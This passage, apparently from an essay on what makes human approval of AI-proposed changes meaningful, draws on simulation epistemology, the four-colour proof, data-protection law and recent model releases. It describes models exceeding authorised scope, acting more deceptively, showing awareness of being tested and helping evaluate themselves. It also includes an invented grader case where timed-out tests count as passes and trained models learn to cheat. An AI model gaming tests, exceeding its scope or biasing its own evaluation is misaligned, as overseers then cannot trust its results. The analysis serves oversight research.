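Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, asked a similar question about computer simulations. They call a process epistemically opaque to someone who can neither access nor survey all the steps of its justification. Most simulations are opaque to everyone, because they have too many steps for a person to check in a reasonable time.

Their answer, computational reliabilism, is that a researcher's belief in a result is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good espresso from a reliable machine makes the next cup more likely to be good, while a good espresso from a bad machine is luck. Unlike Goldman, they also require researchers to have reasons for trusting the methods that establish reliability. They admit they can't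 say where this chain of reasons ends.

They list four sources of reliability, which an approver could look for in an AI evaluator:

- Verification and validation. Staff check that the evaluation software computes what it should, and compare its scores with what models later do in use.
- Robustness. Evaluators built in different ways reach the same result. This is worth less if they tend to miss the same flaws.
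- A record of successes and failures on earlier proposals.
- Expert opinion, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself because an expert's view can be idiosyncratic.

An evaluator's good record can mislead if it comes mostly from cases unlike the one being approved. Suppose an evaluator was right about 99% of 900 kernel changes and 60% of 100 grader changes. It was right about 95% of the time overall, but someone approving a new grader should look at the 60%. The record also applies only to the evaluator that earned it, so a company that switches to a newer model every two months needs to establish a new record each time.

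Under reliabilism, the approver can be justified in believing that the grader is safe, but a company with no approver would be equally justified in believing it. The human judgment lies in the earlier decision to trust this evaluator for this kind of change. That decision can be a good one, and is often more careful than any single approval. The company should record who made it and on what evidence, and should not present a hundred signatures as a hundred separate judgments.

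### Could anyone notice an error?

The position that judgment requires a chance to notice and contest errors is close to Sterz and colleagues' view that an overseer needs both knowledge and the power to act. Taken strictly, this requirement is too strong, because none of the 99 physicists could have noticed every error in their paper, yet they were surely exercising judgment when they published it.

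Taken loosely, it asks almost nothing. An approver *could* read 2,000 test transcripts, in the sense that nobody has locked the folder.

A more useful standard requires that the approver have some way to learn of the evaluator's errors without relying on the evaluator. Otherwise, they would approve whatever it recommended. An engineer might read twenty randomly chosen transcripts, for example, or another team might rerun one of the trials. The approver also needs enough time and authority to act on what these checks find. They could then follow the evaluator's recommendation nearly every time and still be exercising judgment, because they would have stopped following it if the checks had found problems.

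### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have argued for fifty years about a similar case, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours.

Appel and Haken began their proof by supposing that some map needs a fifth colour, and took the smallest such map. They listed more than 1,400 arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. They then showed that it couldn't contain any, because for each arrangement one can shrink the map, colour the smaller version with four colours, and use that colouring to colour the original with four. So no map needs a fifth colour. Checking all the arrangements took over a thousand hours of computer time. In a later account, Appel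 and Haken acknowledged that the computations made the proof "longer than has traditionally been considered acceptable".

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem meant changing what a proof is. Until then, he wrote, a proof had been a convincing argument that a mathematician could survey from beginning to end and write out in formal logic. Nobody could survey this proof, and mathematicians believed a crucial step because a computer program had run successfully. Tymoczko thought this made the proof more like an experiment.

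Tymoczko also imagined mathematicians on Mars who trusted a genius named Simon so much that they accepted "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought citing a computer had the same form, and was more respectable only because people had good evidence that computers were reliable. An approver who cites an AI evaluator's recommendation is in much the same position as the Martians, and would need the same kind of evidence that the evaluator is reliable.

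Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check that they have a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, computers gave mathematicians a new way of checking without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that ordinary proofs already depend on facts about the world, such as whether the person doing a long calculation made a mistake. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments entered the dispute, and argue that applying it properly removes some of the supposed problems.

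A simpler proof of the four-color theorem in 1997 cut the list to 633 arrangements but still needed a computer. Robin Thomas, who co-wrote it, said the following year in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not yet fully understood". *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) describes the problem as still causing controversy.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a version of the proof of the four color theorem that Coq could check. Coq is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Gonthier's version covered the whole argument, including the part that had needed a computer.

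People still can't survey the proof, but they have much less to take on trust. Before 2005, they had to believe that special-purpose programs had worked correctly. Now they have to trust Coq's small core, which a person can read and which also checks thousands of unrelated proofs, and make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem. Anyone who doubts the result can run the check again. This satisfies the reliabilist, and it lets people find errors without the original authors' help. It doesn't give anyone a better idea of why four colours are enough.

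### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Lean, another proof assistant, works similarly. Its core, called the kernel, checks the finished proof. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, the same model produced the arguments and translated them into Lean. This would be a serious conflict of interest in most kinds of evaluation, but it hardly matters here because the kernel would reject an invalid step from any author.

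On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. By late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean version (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

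OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one invalidated an argument, and with it a construction that the other two used. The company revised fourteen more. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the majority that Lean had not checked. For those, a reader has to trust the model or find an expert willing to read the paper, and experts are scarce. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had been verified in Lean.

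Even when a proof passes, people have to check what it proves. In September, OpenAI announced that its system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a written proof and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the two proofs don't correspond. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives examples, such as a step where the written proof takes out the fourth power of a function and the Lean proof takes out its square. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

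So the theorem may well hold, but someone who read the paper and saw that "the proof" had passed would have been wrong about which argument the computer had checked. Such a mismatch is hard to rule out automatically. *Unit* (2026) proposes writing formal proofs so that each named idea and step in the text has a matching piece of code for a person to compare, but it does not claim that a match proves the two are the same.

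OpenAI has kept private the 1,147-page proof of another result, on Yang–Mills theory in physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Everyone else is in B's position in Hardwig's formula, able to judge the five physicists but not the proof.

The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the October release thinks that machine-made arguments still require human understanding, shared checking and responsibility for what people publish (Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026)). Lean can do much of the checking, but people still have to take responsibility and decide which results are worth having.

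### Which parts of an approval could a small checker handle?

Some claims in a proposal are precise enough for a program that people can read and rerun:

| Claim | What a small checker could confirm | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A faster kernel gives the same results | The two programs never differ by more than a stated amount | How large a difference is harmless |
| The grader never accepts code that runs out of time | A proof about the grader's source code | Whether the formal definition of "accepts" is the one people care about |
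| The proposing agent can't edit the tests | No rule in the permission system allows it | Whether the rules describe the real system |
| This model scored 76% on these tests | The files' digital fingerprints match, and the average is correct | Whether the tests measure anything useful |
| The successor won't cheat in real use | Nothing, so far | Nearly everything |

Even the first row needs human judgment, because computers round numbers. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order can therefore give slightly different results, and somebody has to decide how large a difference to accept.

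The permission check, like the Navier–Stokes proof, is only as reliable as the match between the formal description and what it describes. OpenAI's September safety case made a mistaken assumption about internet access, and a checker that relied on the same assumption would have passed the safety case.

Nobody knows how to write the statement for the last row, because "won't cheat" has no formal definition that covers everything people mean by it. Researchers can prove only limited properties of some neural networks, such as that tiny changes to a particular image won't change its label. If an AI system supplied a definition of "won't cheat", the approver would have to judge it, and a proof that the successor satisfied a bad definition could be more misleading than no proof.

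### What the law counts as a human decision

Data-protection law has dealt with this question for longer than AI developers have. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but these generally come with rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

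Under European regulators' 2018 guidance, a company cannot avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm". The human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's step had counted, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA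 would have had no duty to tell her.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify in regulations what does or doesn't count. The Act also lets organisations make more decisions automatically than the EU rule does, if they provide safeguards.

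None of these rules covers the approval of a new model, because that is not a decision about a particular person. But the reasoning in SCHUFA carries over well. The court looked at what determined the outcome, not at who handled the file last. By that reasoning, if the approver nearly always follows the AI evaluator's recommendation, that recommendation starts to look like the decision.

The court's decision is compatible with Hardwig's view that it is rational to rely heavily on a better-informed source, because they address different questions. A lender may be quite rational to follow a good credit score. The court was deciding where the duty to explain and the right to object should apply, and it put them where the outcome was really determined. An AI developer could follow the same principle by requiring separate approval of the evaluator's criteria, tests and error rates.

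An approver may often agree with the evaluator without relying heavily on it, since both could be right for separate reasons. To test for reliance, the company could give reviewers old proposals with the same evidence, but show half the reviewers a recommendation to approve and the other half a recommendation to refuse. It would explain the experiment to them afterwards. If 90% of the first group approved and 30% of the second did, the recommendation alone would have decided about 60 of every 100 cases.

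### Gathering, weighing and recommending

"AI-assisted" covers very different arrangements, and a record of an approval should make clear which one it was. For the new grader, an AI system might do any of the following:

- Gather evidence, by running tests and finding the transcripts where the model behaved worst. The approver still decides what the evidence means. But choosing twenty transcripts out of 2,000 already shapes the decision, so the approver should also see some chosen at random.
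- Weigh evidence, by deciding which problems are serious. This is easy to overlook, because the result still reads like a report of facts. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewer raised many of the right objections but buried them among minor ones.
- Recommend a decision. The approver can still disagree, but they now start from somebody else's answer.

The arrangement also depends on who the evaluator is. If it is the same model as the proposer, it may not be neutral, which is Hardwig's reason for not deferring. Even an honest copy could share the proposer's blind spots. A proof that Lean can check is a rare exception, but for most safety evidence the company would still need the compelling justification that Clymer and colleagues ask for. Developers already use models in their own evaluation (see "What do developers' approvals rest on today, and what would a fuller one contain?").

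What matters most is probably who set the criteria. In the note on Anthropic's research speed-up that only Claude had checked, Kwa estimated a researcher's gain by raising the eightfold increase in code to the power of the share of time spent coding, which he took to be a half:

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

Anyone with a calculator can confirm this, but it is harder to establish whether AI-written code is as concise as the old code. If it is 1.83 times as long for the same function, which Kwa calls a sketchy estimate, a more detailed version of his model gives a gain of only about 1.8 to 2.1. Even if Claude had checked the algebra perfectly, that would not have shown how concise the code is. Kwa chose and stated the assumptions, so the estimate is still his judgment, and readers can disagree with it.

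An approver can do the same for the grader. Suppose she writes down beforehand that she will refuse it if cheating rises by more than half a percentage point on tasks chosen by another team. An AI system then runs every test and reports a rise of 0.2 points. She did none of the testing, but she decided what would count against the grader and how much of it to accept. If the AI system had also proposed the tasks and the half-point limit, and she had agreed because they looked reasonable, her approval would mean only that she didn't object.

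## What do developers' approvals rest on today, and what would a fuller one contain?

Approvers who set their own criteria still need evidence of whether a change meets them. The best public record of the evidence developers use comes from model releases, because developers publish far less about the individual changes that went into a model.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concludes that it can't come close to replacing the company's researchers, and that internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in development. It also concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.

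The first conclusion depends on which models Anthropic counts and how much of the speed-up it attributes to AI. According to thezvi, the Opus 5.5 card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Infobae reports that the Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7, and that METR's November estimate of about 2 was higher because it included unreleased models. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, as METR guessed, the speed-up due to AI is about 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 times, just under the threshold. At the top of METR's range, where development is three times as fast, the same calculation gives 2.6 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

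In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, promised on 5 November that the company would within weeks publish its own analysis covering where it stands against its policy.

Anthropic also reports that outside testing was consistent with its finding on research speed. METR (2026) did some of that testing, with ten business days of access and five tasks. One task was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not try to verify that Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies, and it did not assess alignment. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

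The main new evidence on alignment is an automated audit of roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the audit the company's most comprehensive alignment test and reports that no earlier model did better. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to the test. But when Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

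The "low" rating doesn't simply follow from the audit. In July, Anthropic had rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low", so the better-behaved model has the worse rating. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic refers readers to the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and mainly about two other models. An important step is the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports it with four arguments:

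- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes
- the particular training that these models received
- the results of the alignment assessment

How far these arguments together reduce the odds of hidden misalignment depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. If each alone would cut the odds to a third, four independent arguments would cut them by a factor of 81. But if all four relied on Anthropic having been able to spot hidden aims in the past, the combined reduction might be closer to a factor of three. The strength of the combined case matters a great deal because Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if pervasive misalignment exists.

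### METR's objections to a staff survey

Anthropic had relied even more on judgment in February, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. One question was whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 acknowledges that the model had roughly reached the benchmark scores at which the company could no longer easily rule this out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on impressions of the model's work and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could do the job with current or near-future tools.

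If the 16 respondents were a random sample, up to 17% of staff could still have disagreed (the 95% bound, since 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). Some respondents also thought that a powerful enough scaffold would already suffice. In one test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance.

Anthropic's February risk report also used a staff survey. METR reviewed the report's argument and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the risk, well before it replaced any researcher.

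METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this conclusion on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Some of that evidence appeared only after the release, so the people who approved the model couldn't have used it.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was breaking down. In July, he complained in *Claude Opus 5* that models had reached the top of the autonomy tests and that the company was "going on vibes". That is a little harsh, since expert judgment is better than a test every model passes. But staff should have to write down in advance what would change their minds, or the approver can't tell whether they would have judged a dangerous model any differently.

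### OpenAI's refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it at the end of September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which Jain did not name in the published account.

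Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model was also better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or giving up before a task was complete. Jain described a conflict between making a model persistent and keeping it within limits, since one that pushes through obstacles may also push through limits. An approver who had seen only the capability results would have had good reason to approve the model.

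The refusal is also evidence that a successor does not always inherit good behaviour. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, it reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and it listed changes to grading in reinforcement learning among its alignment improvements. The next version was worse than Astra at staying within scope.

Even the earlier improvement is uncertain. Transformer points out that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being tested. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute also found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

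OpenAI refused a finished model on alignment grounds shortly before its planned launch, so refusal was a real option. But the public can't see what the bar was or how far the model fell below it. Jain also said that the bar is particularly high for models that will be released to users. An approver concerned with self-improvement would want to know what bar applies when staff use a model to build the next one.

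### Models that help to evaluate themselves

When evaluating Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the model itself to debug the evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could use this access to influence the measurements. It considered the risk insignificant because it thought models trained in its usual way were unlikely to have dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

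The second reason is partly circular, because the search for dangerous goals may have used software the model had worked on. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on an online forum, objects that Anthropic acknowledges this circularity but doesn't resolve it. Anthropic also warns that teams may come to accept code changes they don't fully understand.

A company could reduce the problem by keeping a copy of the evaluation software from before the model's first edit. Staff would run a sample of the tests with both versions, and a person would read every change that affected a score. This would expose a model whose edits had made its own results look better, though it wouldn't catch a bug in both versions.

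Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of its research they lead, which produced the 26% figure for August. Suppose the true share is *t*, the rater recognises AI-led work with probability *s*, and it wrongly labels other work as AI-led with probability *e*. The reported share is then

*ts* + (1 − *t*)*e*.

With *s* = 90% and *e* = 10%, a reported 26% means a true share of 20%. With *s* = 70% and *e* = 5%, the same figure means a true share of about 32%. These error rates are invented, but people could estimate the real ones by rating a few hundred pieces of work without seeing the model's answers.

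The August risk report includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Such a review is useful mainly for the flaws it finds, because people can check them.

### An invented proposal: four points for 15% less compute

The following proposal and its figures are invented, and expand on the coding grader example. An AI agent proposes a new grader for reinforcement learning and claims that a small model trained with it scores 74% on a coding test, up from 70%, with 15% less compute. The company wants to use the grader in its next large run, which would cost $50 million, so the same 15% saving would come to $7.5 million. A trial run on a small model costs $200,000.

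| What the approver needs | Cost | Finding that should lead to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: every change since the last approval | 2 hours | The patch also alters the coding test or the monitoring |
| A training plan for one named run | 16 hours | Nobody could stop the run or go back to the old grader |
| A replicated gain | 40 hours, $2.2 million | The gain disappears when another team tests it |
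| Alignment tests | 120 hours, $20,000 | Cheating rises by more than 0.5 percentage points |
| A tested rationale | 40 hours, $0.8 million | The explanation fails, and nothing else supports using the grader at full size |
| Demonstrated understanding | 52 hours | Nobody can explain where the saving comes from |
| A statement of what AI checked | 4 hours | An important result rests only on the proposing model's word |

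The total is 274 hours, or almost seven working weeks for one person, and about $3 million, so a company could do all this for a new grader but not for every faster kernel. The 52 hours for understanding follow from Bodkin and colleagues' estimates for their pilot.

**Scope and plan.** Any change to a grader needs approval, however small. The patch turns out to replace 300 practice tasks too, so the approver sends those back as a separate proposal. Otherwise nobody could tell which change produced the gain. The plan identifies the run, limits retries and specifies who can stop the run.

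The agent tried 50 graders on the same 500 problems, so choosing the best could account for as much as 4.6 points of the gain. Another team therefore tests the gain on fresh problems, using the same harness for every model. In Anthropic's tests for the Opus 4.6 card, a change of harness raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on command-line tasks from 57.5% to 64.7%. The team also decides beforehand how to count solutions that cheat, because that choice greatly changed METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

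It trains three groups of small models: the old grader with full compute, the old grader with 15% less, and the new grader with 15% less. The second group is needed because the old grader might do just as well with less compute, in which case the new grader would not be responsible for the saving. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, four runs per group give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gain.

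Suppose the new grader beats the old one at full compute by 3 points. The standard error is 2 × √(2/4) ≈ 1.4 points, so the true gain is probably between 0.2 and 5.8. This result is less impressive than the agent's claim, but it isn't a reason to refuse approval.

**Alignment.** A different team writes 3,000 tasks on which cheating would raise the score. Models trained with the old grader cheat on 30 of them (1.0%), and those trained with the new grader cheat on 66 (2.2%). If the trials are independent, the increase is between about 0.6 and 1.8 points. Even the low end is above the limit the approver set in advance, so she should refuse. The gain in coding is real, as GPT-6.1 Astra's gains apparently were, but the company can keep using the old grader.

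METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also recommends analysing a developer's internal incidents and whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. Here the approver would ask whether anyone had trained the models on earlier versions of these tasks. If so, a low rate of cheating would have been less reassuring.

**The rationale.** The agent explains that the grader runs the most revealing tests first and rejects a solution as soon as it fails one. The approver can check this explanation with simple arithmetic. Grading takes 20% of the run's compute, so the grader must do 75% less work to save 15% of the total. But 60% of solutions pass, and those still have to go through every test. If all solutions take about the same compute to grade, rejecting the other 40% instantly would save only 40% of the grading work, or 8% of the run's compute, so the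 remaining 7% must come from something else.

**Understanding.** In the oral examination, an auditor asks the responsible engineer where the improvement comes from. The engineer searches the code and finds that the grader stops any test after two seconds and counts it as passed. The models may therefore have learned to write code that stalls on difficult cases.

If the approver had started with the calculator and the examination, she would have found the fault before spending $2.2 million on the replication. When any failed check is enough to refuse and the checks fail independently, the expected cost is lowest if the company starts with the check that has the highest chance of leading to refusal per dollar. Suppose the examination costs $10,000 and has a 20% chance of leading to refusal, while the replication has a 30% chance. Starting with the examination would cost about $1.77 million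 on average, compared with about $2.21 million for starting with the replication.

In the second attempt, the agent counts a stopped test as a failure. The saving falls to 6%, or $3 million, which is about what the checks cost. The case for the grader therefore rests mostly on better code.

In another 3,000 trials, models trained with the revised grader cheat 1.1% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the old one. The true increase could still be as large as 0.6 points, which is over the limit, so 3,000 trials aren't enough to approve this version, though they were enough to refuse the first. With 10,000 trials for each grader and the same rates, the upper end would fall to about 0.4 points, below the limit.

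Along with the approval, the approver signs a statement of what AI checked and what people did. It records that another company's model scored the cheating tests, and that two people read the 20 most suspicious transcripts and 20 chosen at random. It also records that a different team wrote the tasks, that she set the limit herself, and that this was the second attempt. She approves the grader for the named run only, on condition that the team repeats the cheating tests at each checkpoint and returns to the old grader if the increase exceeds half a point.
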